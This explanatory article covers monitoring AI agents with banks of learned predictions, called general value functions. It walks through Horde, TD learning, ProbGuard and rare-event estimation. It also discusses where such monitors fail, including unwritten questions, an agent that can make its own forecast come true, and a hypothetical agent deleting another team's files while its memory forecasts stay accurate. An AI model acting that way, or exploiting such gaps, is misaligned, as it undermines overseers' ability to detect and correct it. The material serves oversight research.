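# Monitoring an AI agent with a bank of predictions about its own future

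## Value functions and predictions about an agent's future

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot, a game-playing program, or a language model that runs commands on a computer. One way to monitor an agent is to run a set of learned predictions alongside it, each answering a fixed question about what comes next, such as how long until the robot hits something or how likely a person is to step in during the next minute. The set is a question bank, and whoever reads the answers is the overseer.

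The technique comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from the consequences of their actions. Researchers developed it mainly so that robots could learn about their surroundings. Very little published work applies it directly to oversight, so most of the evidence comes from robotics, control and research on explaining what agents do.

### Return and value

Consider, as an example, a robot vacuum cleaner that makes one decision a minute. Its *state* is everything about the machine and the flat that affects what happens next, including its position, its charge and where the dust lies. Its sensors detect only part of the state. Its *actions* are to keep sweeping, change rooms or head for the charging dock. A *policy* is the rule, deterministic or random, that it uses to choose an action, such as "sweep until the charge drops below a fifth, then return to the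 dock". After each action it receives a *reward*, which is a single number. In this example, the reward is the grams of dust it picked up in that minute.

The *return* is the total of the rewards still to come. Most work in the field shrinks distant rewards by a *discount*, a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every further step of delay:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

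If the machine picks up 3, 2 and 4 grams over the next three minutes and nothing afterwards, the undiscounted return is 9. With γ = 0.9, it is 3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 4 = 8.04.

The return can't be known in advance, since it depends on where the dust is and perhaps on a random choice of room, but its average can be estimated. The *value function* gives, for each state, the expected return if the agent starts there and follows a given policy. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, describe it as the exact numerical answer to a precise question: what would the return be from here if the agent followed this policy? A learning system's estimate is an approximate answer to the same question. Their version also fixes the first action, which makes it possible to compare continuing to sweep with turning back. Engineers usually want value functions for this comparison, because an agent can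 use it to improve its policy.

### From reward to any signal

The definition works for any signal, such as minutes, bumps or kilowatts, and not only for reward. The discount γ can also be read as the probability, at each step, that the sum continues. With a γ of 0.9, the sum runs for ten steps on average. Under this reading, γ can differ from state to state.

Sutton and colleagues take both freedoms at once. Their *general value function* (GVF) is

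q(s, a; π, γ, r, z) = E[ Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a, later actions from π, stopping time T from γ ]

with Gₜ = r(Sₜ₊₁) + r(Sₜ₊₂) + … + r(S_T) + z(S_T).

The agent starts in state s, takes action a and then follows the policy π. The total is the sum of the signal r at every state it reaches until γ ends the count, plus the signal z for the state where the count ends. The value function gives the average of this total over all the possible futures.

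The four inputs π, γ, r and z are the *question functions*, because between them they fix what the number means. The policy π is the course of action that the question is about, and the agent need not be following it. The *continuation function* γ gives, for each state, the chance that the count carries on past it. Nothing happens to the agent when a count ends. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a race, where one question may stop at the halfway mark and another, for the racer's spouse, when the racer comes home for dinner. The per-step signal r is what accumulates along the way, and the terminal signal z is a one-off amount that depends on how things ended. For the vacuum cleaner, four questions might look like this:

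| Question | Policy π | Continuation γ | Per-step signal r | Terminal signal z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many minutes until it docks? | its present policy | 1 away from the dock, 0 on it | 1 | 0 |
| How likely is the battery to die before it docks? | its present policy | 1 while it runs, 0 once docked or dead | 0 | 1 if dead, 0 if docked |
| How much dust will it collect in the next ten minutes or so? | its present policy | 0.9 everywhere | grams of dust | 0 |
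| How long would it need to get home if it turned back now? | always head for the dock | 1 away from the dock, 0 on it | 1 | 0 |

The answer to the battery question is a probability, because the average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the chance that it is 1. If there is any chance that the machine stays under the sofa for good, the expected number of minutes to the dock is infinite, and a learned number like "14 minutes" is an estimate of some other quantity.

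Later work mostly uses three question functions. It combines everything that a prediction adds up into one signal, the *cumulant*, which replaces reward. The older form converts directly, with r + (1 − γ)z as the cumulant on arriving in a state. Adam White's *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge* (2015) uses z for the cumulant. Four years earlier, z had stood for the terminal signal, so the two notations are easy to confuse. In White's driving examples, the cumulant could be the car's fuel consumption, the temperature outside, or a signal that is 1 whenever the car is too close to the one in front. The sum could stop when it starts to rain.

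Some events can't be identified from a single state. A robot that drives into a wall and stays where it was is in the same state as before, so detecting the bump also requires knowing that it tried to move. Martha White's *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) therefore lets the continuation function depend on the whole transition, meaning the state before, the action and the state after. With this, one can predict a simulated taxi's chance of hitting a wall in a grid of streets. More broadly, White argues for keeping the environment's dynamics separate from the questions people ask about it. This separation lets an overseer add a question without changing the agent or its task.

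### Learning from one step to the next

The obvious way to learn an answer is to write down the prediction, wait for the outcome and compare. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning* does not wait. It corrects each prediction toward the next step's cumulant plus the next step's prediction. If the agent moves from state S to state S′, and v is the current table of predictions, then

δ = cumulant + γ(S′) × v(S′) − v(S)

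v(S) ← v(S) + α × δ

where δ is the TD error and α, the step size, is a small positive number.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner is in the kitchen and the predicted time to the dock is 12 minutes. A minute later it is in the hall, where the prediction is 8. The cumulant for that minute is 1, and γ in the hall is 1. So δ = 1 + 1 × 8 − 12 = −3, and with a step size of 0.1 the kitchen's prediction moves from 12 to 11.7. The machine has not docked yet, so this correction comes entirely from the difference between an earlier estimate and a later one. On the step that reaches the dock, γ is 0, so the next prediction drops out of the sum and the update uses a real outcome. Later runs through the flat carry the effect of that outcome back to earlier predictions, room by room. The method's weakness is that if the hall's prediction of 8 is badly wrong, the kitchen's prediction moves toward a wrong number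 until the hall's improves.

The agent can use the same minute of experience to update its battery prediction. Suppose the predicted chance of a dead battery was 0.10 in the kitchen and is 0.06 in the hall. The cumulant is 0, so δ = 0 + 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04, and the prediction for the kitchen falls to 0.096. The agent has now corrected two unrelated predictions from one step of experience, and it could have corrected two thousand in the same way.

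### Horde

Sutton and colleagues built the Horde architecture on this fact. It consists of many learners, called *demons*, each with one question and its own weights. The demons learn independently but from the same stream of experience, produced by whatever policy the agent is actually following (the *behaviour policy*).

The demons also share their inputs. A real robot rarely gets exactly the same sensor readings twice, so a table with one entry per state would not work. Horde instead turns the readings and the action into a long list of zeros and ones, called *features*. For example, one feature might be 1 whenever a distance reading falls within a certain range. A demon's prediction is the sum of its weights on the features that are currently 1, and the TD error adjusts those weights. What a demon learns in one place therefore carries over to places with similar sensor readings, even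 if the places actually differ.

For a given set of features, each demon needs a constant amount of time and memory per step, however long it has been running, and the team ran thousands of demons in real time from laptop computers. Adam White adds that an update takes the same time and memory whether the question is about two seconds ahead or two hours ahead, a property he calls independence of span. By contrast, a system that waits for outcomes has to store every feature list until the outcome arrives. A system that predicts one step ahead and feeds its output back in to predict further has to repeat the calculation for every step. White claims a saving only in computation, and a long-range question may still need a great deal of data.

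Sutton and colleagues distinguish prediction demons from control demons. A *prediction demon* estimates what would happen under a given *target policy*, the policy its question is about. A *control demon* works out its own target policy, always favouring the action that its current estimates rate highest. In one test, a control demon learned from about eight and a half hours of random wandering and then, when given control of the robot, typically turned it straight toward a lamp. Its target policy was very different from the behaviour policy that had produced the data, so it needed *off-policy learning* and an algorithm that stays stable under it. A question bank needs mostly prediction demons, but an overseer could use a control demon to estimate how far the agent could drive up some signal from the present state if it tried.

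Some demons depend on others. A prediction demon can use a control demon's policy, for instance to estimate how bright the light will be once the robot has followed a wall to its end. One demon's output can also serve as another's signal. If one demon has learned to estimate whether the robot is near an obstacle, a second can predict whether the robot will be near one at the end of the wall. An error in the first demon's estimate then affects every prediction that uses it.

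### Predictions as testable knowledge

Horde builds on a research programme on *predictive knowledge*, much of which goes back to Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *Self Verification, The Key to AI* he proposed the Verification Principle: an AI can build and maintain knowledge only as far as it can check that knowledge itself. A companion essay, Sutton (2001), shows how much this demands. "There is a book on the table" is easy to write down, but to check it a robot needs to predict what it would see and feel if it reached out and picked the book up.

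General value functions supply such an account for anything that fits their form. The question functions define what a prediction means, and the prediction is accurate to the extent that it matches the value they define. Ring (2021) goes much further in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, a paper whose substance dates from about 2013. He holds that "my keys are in my pocket" is simply the prediction that I would find keys if I put my hand in my pocket, and that all knowledge reduces to predictions of this sort about one's own senses and actions. An overseer can use the predictions without settling whether accurate prediction amounts to knowledge.

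Sutton wanted systems that check themselves so that their designers would not have to. The same property helps an overseer who does want to check the system, because a prediction that the agent can check against later experience can also be checked by an outsider with the log. For example, an overseer can score "the battery will die before docking, probability 0.05" by looking in the log for whichever event happens first, without trusting the agent's account of itself. "The agent is behaving safely" is hard to score because it is unclear what to look for or when to stop looking.

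The check has limits. A general value function is an average, so one dead battery does not refute a prediction of 0.05. Testing it takes many such predictions and a count of how often the battery died. Sutton and colleagues concede that one can rarely measure the error exactly. If the agent never follows a policy, the log does not contain the outcome of following it. The prediction is also about a signal, so if the bump sensor is broken, a demon can predict its readings perfectly and still be useless for predicting collisions with furniture.

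The Horde team chose their first two questions, how long until the robot hits an obstacle and how long it needs to stop, because the answers might help with safety. But they didn't set out to build a monitor either, and they said they offered "only suggestive comments" on how to use what the demons learn.

Since then the programme has moved mostly toward agents that use their own predictions. *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning* (2022) studies a system whose behaviour policy learns to take actions that improve its many predictions. Sutton's current proposal is OaK, short for "options and knowledge"; an option is a policy together with a rule for when to stop following it. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), an abstract for one of his talks published by the Alberta research institute Amii, describes an agent whose parts all learn continually. The agent constructs a new feature of the world, sets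 itself the subtask of bringing that feature about, learns an option that does so, learns a model of what the option leads to, and plans with the model. The Horde paper had listed such models, built from general value functions, as future work.

OaK is still a plan, and Sutton told an audience in Shanghai in July 2026 that he could not yet build it, according to Hu (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*. That month he also started a company, Oak Lab, to pursue an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. OaK's direction is awkward for oversight. According to Hu, Sutton argues that the agent should have complete authority to define its own subproblems, but a question bank is useful to an overseer largely because people wrote the questions and the agent cannot change them.

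### Where the predictor sits

Two predictors can address the same question from very different positions, and the position affects how much an overseer should make of the answer.

A *separate predictor* sits outside the agent, has its own weights, and works from a log of the agent's sensor readings, actions and messages. Horde has a similar design, although its inventors count the demons as parts of one overall agent. Adam White's demons passively observe a stream of features and actions, and for questions about the agent's present policy, the TD update does not use any information about how the agent chose those actions. For questions about other policies, the off-policy update divides by the probability with which the agent chose the action it took, and an overseer of somebody else's system may not have that probability.

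A predictor can instead use the agent's internals. Most current agents are neural networks, which compute intermediate numbers called activations on the way to an output. A *probe* is a small model trained to estimate some quantity from these activations. It may detect a coming failure before the failure shows in the agent's actions. But a probe is specific to one network, and further training of the agent may change what the activations mean.

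In *self-prediction*, an agent forecasts its own behaviour, as when someone asks a language model what it would do in a given situation. No outside system has the same access to whatever will produce the action. But the same agent produces both the forecast and the behaviour, so a fault in the agent can distort both. The agent can also act to make its forecast come true.

Some designs fit more than one of these categories. For example, an engineer can add an extra output to the agent's own network and train it to predict the time to the next collision. If the rest of the network stays frozen, the extra output is a probe. If the training also changes layers that the policy uses, installing the monitor alters the agent.

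## Writing an oversight concern as a predictive question

### Time to an obstacle and time to stop

Sutton and colleagues posed two questions that they thought might help keep a robot safe, each short enough to fit on one line of a table. Their robot, the Critterbot, was custom-built, with three wheels and infrared proximity sensors along its sides and tail. Each time step lasted about 30 milliseconds.

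| Question | Target policy | Per-step signal | Terminal signal | Continuation function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long until it hits an obstacle? | always drive forward | 1 | 0 | 0 if the front proximity reading is above a threshold, otherwise 1 |
| How long does it need to stop? | always stop | 1 | 0 | 0 if the wheel's speed is below a threshold, otherwise 1 |

Both answers are in time steps, so 50 means about a second and a half. Writing the questions this way also narrows the meaning of everyday words. An "obstacle" is now a sensor reading above a threshold, so a black curtain that reflects little infrared light might never count as one.

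To learn the time to an obstacle, the robot repeatedly drove at a wall at a constant speed, cycling between forward, reverse and rest. The demon's only input was which of 26 ranges the front sensor's reading fell in. In the three ranges the team plotted, its predictions agreed well with the true number of steps. For the stopping question, the robot alternated between spinning at full speed and resting, and the input was one of eight ranges of wheel speed. The team started the robot on carpet, suspended it with its wheels in the air after its 338th visit to a high-speed range, and put it on a wooden floor after the 534th. Each time, the prediction moved to the new stopping time, although nothing in the demon's input identified the floor.

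The published results are graphs without error figures, and each run had a single demon. They are good evidence that a robot can learn such answers, but weak evidence about how far to rely on them. The demon also needed repeated stops to re-adapt after the floor changed. On the first few stops it was still predicting for the old floor, and that is when a wrong prediction could do the most harm.

An overseer could compare the two predictions and take notice when the robot needs more time to stop than it has before reaching the obstacle. This comparison errs toward caution, because a braking robot covers less ground than one that keeps its speed. Sutton and colleagues suggest using both predictions to adjust a robot's behaviour, but they did not build a system that does this.

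### From a worry to question functions

People usually state an oversight concern as a sentence about a bad outcome. To turn that sentence into a general value function, they have to decide what in the log counts as the event (the cumulant), when the count ends (the continuation function), and whose behaviour the question is about (the target policy).

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) starts from the example of a household robot run by a language model. The robot puts water on to boil, and then someone asks it to fetch a parcel from the porch. It must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The relevant facts in the log are whether the stove is on, where the robot is, and how long it has been away. Experts in the field specify which combinations are unsafe. ProbGuard reduces each moment to a list of true-or-false conditions, counts how often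 each list follows each other list in recorded runs, and uses those frequencies to calculate the chance of never reaching an unsafe list. In one illustration, the robot is about to leave with the stove on, and the chance of never reaching an unsafe combination is 0.86.

The same worry can be written as a general value function whose target policy is the robot's current policy. The cumulant is 1 on the step that enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The continuation function is 0 on that step and at the end of the task, and 1 everywhere else. The function's value is the probability that the robot breaks the rule before the task ends, which is 0.14 in the illustration.

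To track the ten minutes, the state has to include a clock, because a snapshot of the stove and the robot's position does not show how long the robot has been gone. Wang and colleagues handle deadlines with a countdown. A trigger starts it, the required response cancels it, and if it runs out, the system enters a violation state that it never leaves. In a traffic rule they use as an illustration, a car at a green light with nothing in the way has 100 control cycles, or ten seconds, to start moving. Including the countdown in the state lets a prediction treat a missed deadline like any other event.

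It is also easy to end the count at the wrong point. Martha White gives the example of three positions in a row, where the agent finishes by moving right from the last position, which puts it back on the first. Suppose the count adds 1 for each step and ends when the agent arrives at the first position. An agent that steps back from the second position to the first then appears to have finished in one step, when it still has the whole job to do. The count should end only when the agent moves right from the last position. Similarly, if an overseer asks how long a delivery robot will take and ends the count whenever the robot is at the depot, a robot that turned back halfway will appear to have completed its delivery.

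Questions like these are still rare for agents built on language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that ProbGuard was the only study in its collection to treat safety as a probability. The survey proposes converting ordinary rules in the same way, so that "authenticate before data access" becomes a limit of 0.01 on the probability of data access without authentication. Predictive questions also suit text generation. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) scores a partial answer by the probability that the finished answer will be safe. It treats each word or word fragment as an action, and the only signal comes at the end, 1 if the answer is safe and 0 if it is unsafe.

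### Four forms of one question

Even with the event settled, there are several questions to ask about it. Suppose an agent runs jobs on a shared server and must not exceed a memory limit. At each step it is either in Routine, with plenty of memory free, or in Near-limit. From Near-limit it may breach the limit, or a person may stop it, and either of these ends the run. The chances for the next step are:

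| From | Routine | Near-limit | Breach | Stopped by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-limit | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

We can use this table to calculate what a perfect demon would report. A real overseer would not have the table, so a demon would have to learn its answers from the log.

The *expected hitting time* is the average number of steps until the run ends. The cumulant is 1 on every step, and the continuation function is 0 at either ending and 1 elsewhere. Writing P(s′|s) for the chance of moving from s to s′, the recursion is

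h(s) = 1 + Σ P(s′|s) h(s′), with h = 0 at both endings.

For Routine, this gives h(R) = 1 + 0.95 h(R) + 0.05 h(N), and for Near-limit, h(N) = 1 + 0.6 h(R) + 0.2 h(N). The solution is h(R) = 85 steps and h(N) = 65 steps.

The *probability within a fixed horizon* is the chance of a breach in the next k steps. It needs one prediction for each horizon, and each builds on the next shorter one:

pₖ(s) = P(breach|s) + Σ P(s′|s) pₖ₋₁(s′), with p₀ = 0 and the sum over Routine and Near-limit only.

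Within one step, the chance is 0 from Routine and 0.1 from Near-limit. Within two steps, it is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 from Routine and 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.12 from Near-limit.

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prefer this form because people can read it directly. They hold that temporal-difference learning does not apply to it directly, since the horizon is limited and the quantity is not a sum. The recursion handles the limited horizon by keeping a separate prediction for each number of steps remaining. It expresses the quantity as a sum by counting breaches and stopping at the first, so the total can only be 0 or 1. A horizon of 100 steps therefore needs 100 predictions. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a variant that adds up several observed steps before relying on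 a prediction. With ten observed steps at a time, the same horizon needs only ten predictions. An overseer may also want only a few horizons. *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2026), for instance, tests a monitor on a simulated traffic problem at 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 steps.

The *discounted event count* adds up events and gives later ones less weight. With c equal to 1 on arrival at a breach and 0 otherwise, and a discount of 0.9,

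d(s) = Σ P(s′|s) [c(s′) + 0.9 d(s′)], with d = 0 at both endings.

The values are about 0.048 from Routine and 0.153 from Near-limit. A single prediction covers all delays, so this method takes the least computation for a soft horizon. For a horizon of roughly H steps, the discount should be 1 − 1/H. The values here happen to be close to the chances of a breach within ten steps, 0.050 and 0.158.

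These values stay below 1 only because a breach ends the run. If the event can recur, the discounted count can exceed 1, as Chung and colleagues point out, and is then not a probability. For example, an agent that stays above a soft warning level at every step would have a count of 10 at a discount of 0.9. The sum also doesn't show when events happen, since one event soon and several later can produce the same number. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the sum into one expected outcome per future step, up to a horizon of H. For signals between −1 and 1, the omitted later steps contribute at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) in absolute value, which is about 0.05 for H = 50 and a discount of γ = 0.9.

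A *full distribution* gives the chance that the event first happens at step 1, at step 2, and so on. No single expectation contains this, but the fixed-horizon probabilities for every k up to some limit together give the same information up to that limit. From Near-limit, the mean is 65 steps, but a fifth of runs end on the next step and about half last more than 36, so the mean describes neither group well.

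| Answer | Routine | Near-limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected steps to either ending | 85 | 65 |
| Chance of breach within 2 steps | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| Chance of breach within 10 steps | 0.050 | 0.158 |
| Chance of breach within 100 steps | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Chance that the run ends in a breach | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Discounted breach value at 0.9 | 0.048 | 0.153 |

An overseer who watches only the expected time to a breach sees it fall by about a quarter when the agent moves from Routine to Near-limit, but the chance of a breach within two steps rises 24-fold. The mean doesn't reflect this increase because the agent usually returns to Routine and then runs for a long time, and those long runs dominate the average. A very long horizon doesn't help either, because the chance that the run eventually ends in a breach is exactly the same from both states. The horizon has to be close to the time in which the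 overseer could still intervene.

### When one ending conceals another

The hitting times of 85 and 65 steps measure the time until either a breach or a stop by a person. Half of all runs end each way, so these times give little information about how long the server has before a breach. The expected time to a breach alone doesn't help either, because it is infinite when half the runs never have a breach.

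The expected time to a breach is finite only if we assume that the person never steps in. If the 0.1 probability of a stop is added to the probability of staying in Near-limit, the expected time is 150 steps from Routine and 130 from Near-limit. But the person may have stepped in only when a breach was about to happen. In that case, the 0.1 should be added to the probability of a breach, and the expected times fall back to 85 and 65 steps. We can't tell from the log which assumption is right, because it doesn't show what would have happened if the stopped runs had continued.

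A breach forecast can also be low because of the person. If the person becomes more watchful, so that the chance of a stop from Near-limit rises to 0.2 and the chance of staying there drops to 0.1, the share of runs that end in a breach falls from a half to a third, even though the agent is no safer. A bank should therefore keep a separate question for each ending, although it is harder to say what a human stop means.

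*General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (Yan, Sarabi and colleagues, 2026) works out this arrangement in detail for machine failures. It uses one question to predict the time until a machine fails in any way and another for each kind of failure. The cumulant for a given kind is 1 only when the machine enters that failure, and every failure ends the count. On simulated machines with two failure modes, the macro-F1 score for naming the right mode (1 is perfect) was 0.70 when at least four fifths of the monitored life remained and 0.93 in the last fifth. The machines had no operator and essentially no policy, so the way of writing the questions carries over to agents, but the accuracy does not.

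Yan and colleagues also prove that discounting distorts the comparison between endings. A discounted score is the true probability of an ending multiplied by a factor that shrinks the longer the ending takes to arrive. If a run has two equally likely endings, one always after 5 steps and the other always after 50, a discount of 0.9 makes the first ending's score more than 100 times the second's. Rescaling the scores to add up to 1 would then give the slow ending a probability of less than 1%, even though it happens half the time. If the overseer wants to know which ending is coming, the continuation should stay at 1 until the run ends.

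Discounted times also need to be read with caution. Yan and colleagues train their time-to-failure question with a discount of 0.995 and convert the result back to steps with a formula that is exact only when the time to failure is certain. In the server example, with a discount of 0.9, the same formula would turn the true means of 85 and 65 steps into about 23 and 12. These shorter times may be more useful as alarms because they give more weight to early endings, but they are badly wrong as estimates of the average time.

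### The agent's own policy or a different one

Horde's two safety questions are about what would happen if the robot behaved in a specified way, not what it will actually do. The time to an obstacle assumes that the robot drives forward without turning, and the time to stop assumes that it brakes. A robot that always turns away in time may therefore report a short time to an obstacle many times a day without ever touching one.

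The answer to a question about the agent's actual policy is a forecast of what will happen if things go on as they are. Every step in the log is relevant to this forecast, and the overseer can compare it with what happened next. If the agent keeps learning, its policy keeps changing, and so does the correct answer to the same question.

A question about some other policy measures what the agent could still do. For the server agent, one might ask how likely a breach is if it starts no new jobs from now on. Asking both kinds of question is more informative than asking either alone. If the forecast is 0.01 and the agent could also stop safely at any moment, there is a margin of safety. But the forecast might be that low only because the agent is expected to free memory at the last moment. Avoiding a breach then depends on the agent doing so, and asking what happens if it doesn't would show how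 much.

A middle option is to change only the next action and let the agent follow its usual policy afterwards. Ruggeri and colleagues use this to explain why an agent chose one action over another. They predict the outcomes at each future step after the chosen action and after an alternative, then show the difference. Safety critics, which estimate the chance of a later violation for each available action, have the same form. For text, *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* defines the safety of a partial response both for the model writing it and for a different policy that might finish it.

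The log may not contain the evidence needed to answer a what-if question. Horde's robot drove forward and stopped as part of its routine, so its demons had examples of both to learn from. If the server agent has never paused with memory nearly full, the demon has to extrapolate from other situations. Predicting what would happen if nobody stepped in is harder still, because the agent's policy does not control what a person does. A demon could learn the answer only if the log records the person's decisions as well as the agent's.

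### Questions that nobody wrote

A question bank can warn only about events that someone has written a question for. The server agent could delete another team's files while every memory forecast stays accurate. A breach probability of 0.005 would then be correct but give no reassurance about the files, and an overseer who sees many such numbers might be less watchful than one who sees none.

Gaps come from the details of a question as well as from omissions in the list. The definition may be narrower than the worry, as with the curtain that reflects too little infrared light. The log may lack the signal, so nobody could write the question even if they thought of it. The predictor's input may also be too coarse. ProbGuard takes its true-or-false conditions from the safety rule itself, which keeps the model small, but it cannot distinguish two moments that match on those conditions, however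 much they differ otherwise.

Existing rule books are a good source of concerns. Wang and colleagues took their driving rules from an earlier formal version of traffic law and their household rules from a published set of safety tests for robots. Adding a rule mostly takes human effort. Describing the state for ProbGuard took about 200 lines of code for the household robot and 250 for the car, while an extra demon in Horde takes almost no computation to run. It is therefore reasonable to add questions that aren't tied to a particular concern, such as the expected level of every logged signal over the next ten and the next thousand steps. An odd forecast for network traffic might be the first sign of something nobody had imagined, though a person would still have to notice it and work out what it meant.

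### Questions that agents find for themselves

Researchers have also tried to have agents discover their own questions. *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues, 2019) pairs the agent's main network with a question network, which takes in the next few observations and outputs a set of cumulants and, in the Atari experiments, discounts. The main network learns both its task and the answers to these questions. After several updates to the main network, usually ten, the algorithm calculates how a small change to the questions would have affected the agent's errors on its main task during those updates, and shifts the questions in the direction that reduces them. This calculation is called a *meta-gradient* because it follows the effect of a change through the learning process.

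In the hardest test, the agent built its internal picture of the world only by learning to answer the discovered questions. It used that picture for its main task, but training on the main task could not change the picture. The agent learned to behave optimally in two small simulated worlds. On Atari games it did about as well as a strong standard agent, while it learned almost nothing with popular hand-written questions. When training on the main task could also change the picture, the benefit was less consistent. On the ten games that most favoured one set of hand-written questions, adding the discovered ones gave large gains on six, small gains on two and losses on two.

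These questions would be of little use to an overseer. They all concern the agent's current policy, and they keep changing as the agent trains. Their cumulants are unnamed outputs of a neural network. The agent also uses the questions and their answers only during training and doesn't need them to act.

*What Should I Know?* (Kearney, Koop and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to a question bank, since its agent uses its predictions as inputs when it decides what to do. One of the paper's tests, Frost Hollow, contains an actual hazard. The agent gathers heat by standing next to a fire and receives a reward of 1 for every 12 units. Every eight steps, a wind blows for two steps and removes all the heat from an agent that is not in shelter. Experts who had previously worked on the problem chose to predict the wind, while the agent that found its own question mostly settled on predicting its accumulated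 heat.

Over the last 1,000 steps, the agent with the discovered question averaged a total reward of 18.7 out of a possible 50, against 3.3 with the experts' question and 7 with no prediction. Kearney and colleagues do not conclude that the experts' question was bad. In earlier work with a different learning method, many agents with hand-picked predictions had scored around 30. They also point out that the heat prediction carries some information about the wind, because an exposed agent should expect to lose its heat.

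A person watching the agent would still want to know about the wind. Once the agent is in shelter, the wind no longer affects its heat, so a heat forecast can stay level even when a gust is coming. An overseer who read the forecast as a hazard warning would miss any hazard the agent was already avoiding, such as a storm it was sheltering from.

The difficulty is general, because these methods keep a question if it helps the agent earn reward. They have no basis for keeping questions about events that do not affect reward, such as the agent deleting files that its task does not need, and catching such events is a large part of oversight. The same bias may affect what an agent represents internally. Chung and colleagues found that the activations of two kinds of agent did not help predict an event that had no effect on reward.

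Later work has made discovered questions easier to interpret. In *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels*, Nath, Subbaraj and colleagues (2023) train a network to divide an image into separate objects, then derive one cumulant from each. A person can then see roughly which object a question concerns, and could use the list of questions to find things worth asking about. The reward still determines which question is learned about each object. An overseer would need a different criterion, such as whether predicting the answer would have given warning of past incidents, and none of these three papers uses one.

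## Learning many answers from one stream of experience

Once a question has its cumulant, continuation function and target policy, a demon has to learn the answer from the agent's log. Learning methods differ in how much data they need, and the difference is largest for rare events, which are often the ones an overseer most wants to predict.

### Waiting for outcomes or building on other predictions

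*Monte Carlo* estimation averages the outcomes of completed runs. To estimate the chance of a breach from some state, it takes every run that passed through that state and calculates the share that ended in a breach. This gives the right answer with enough runs, but it can require a very large number if breaches are rare.

Suppose a run of the server agent ends in a breach only after four successive stages of trouble. At each stage, the run has a one-in-ten chance of getting worse and otherwise ends safely. The chance of a breach from the first stage is then 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Estimating this chance by counting breaches, with a typical error of a fifth of the true value, takes about 270,000 runs.

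Now suppose the overseer has 1,000 observed steps from each stage, or 4,000 in all. That is enough to estimate each one-in-ten chance to within about a tenth of its value. Multiplying the four estimates gives the chance of a breach, again with a typical error of a fifth. TD learning benefits in the same way, because it builds the prediction at each stage on the prediction at the next. Only the last stage needs data that contain actual breaches.

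This advantage disappears if every run starts at the first stage. Only one run in a thousand reaches the fourth, so collecting 1,000 observations of that stage would take a million runs. Multiplying the four observed fractions would then give exactly the share of runs that ended in a breach, which is also the Monte Carlo estimate. TD needs less data here only if the log has many steps from the later stages.

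Other methods fall between one-step TD and Monte Carlo. One of them, TD(λ), corrects each prediction toward a weighted average of targets. These targets use what the agent observes over one step, two steps, three steps and so on, and then a later prediction for the rest. Setting λ (lambda) to 0 gives the one-step TD update, and setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo.

### A proof for rare events

In *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, Cheng and Weare (2024) proved that the difference in the amount of data needed can be exponential. One of their two test problems is the *mean first-passage time*, another name for the expected hitting time.

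Cheng and Weare's process moves along a row of n states. At each step it moves to a neighbouring state or stays where it is. They ask how long it takes to reach either end. In the long run the process spends most of its time near the middle and the two ends. As n grows, these three peaks in its long-run distribution become sharper, and the process stays near the middle for longer. Cheng and Weare show that the time to escape the middle grows at least as fast as exp(3n/8π), which increases about 1,300-fold between 20 and 80 states. Yet from any state between the ends, the chance of stepping to a given neighbour is always at least 0.13.

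Monte Carlo has to follow the process to an end, so the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with n. Cheng and Weare compared it with *least-squares TD*, which counts how often each state follows each other state, puts these frequencies into the recursion for the hitting time, and solves all the equations at once. The server agent's hitting times of 85 and 65 steps came from the same calculation, but with known probabilities. Cheng and Weare's data were separate single steps, with starting points spread evenly over the states. In simulations with 20, 40 and 80 states, the data needed for a given relative accuracy grew more slowly than n³.

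The second problem was to estimate the chance of reaching one particular end before the other, which has the same form as the chance that a run ends in a breach. This chance shrinks exponentially as n grows if the start is next to the wrong end. The amount of data needed again grew more slowly than n³ for least-squares TD and exponentially for Monte Carlo.

The result is surprising because standard error analysis suggests that it should not hold. When escape takes a very long time, small errors in the transition frequencies can, in the worst case, cause enormous errors in the solution. Errors from counting avoid this worst case because the variance of a transition's frequency shrinks in proportion to the transition's probability, and the proof relies on this.

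The general theorem applies to a finite number of states with a separate table entry for each, and it has three conditions:

- The data must start from every state reasonably often, with a share of at least some constant divided by n.
- It must be possible to get from any state to any other through moves whose probabilities stay above a fixed threshold as n grows.
- Long jumps must become rare quickly as their length increases.

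Under these conditions, the data needed for a given relative accuracy grows no faster than n³.

The condition on starting points is the hardest for an overseer to meet. Cheng and Weare also drew the starting points in proportion to how often the process visits each state, as if they had cut one very long run into pieces. The error of least-squares TD then grew exponentially too, and with 80 states the data usually failed to determine an answer. An agent's ordinary log is much like that long run, because a well-behaved agent is rarely close to a breach. To get the benefit, an overseer would probably have to collect extra data from near-breach states, for example by starting test runs there in a simulator.

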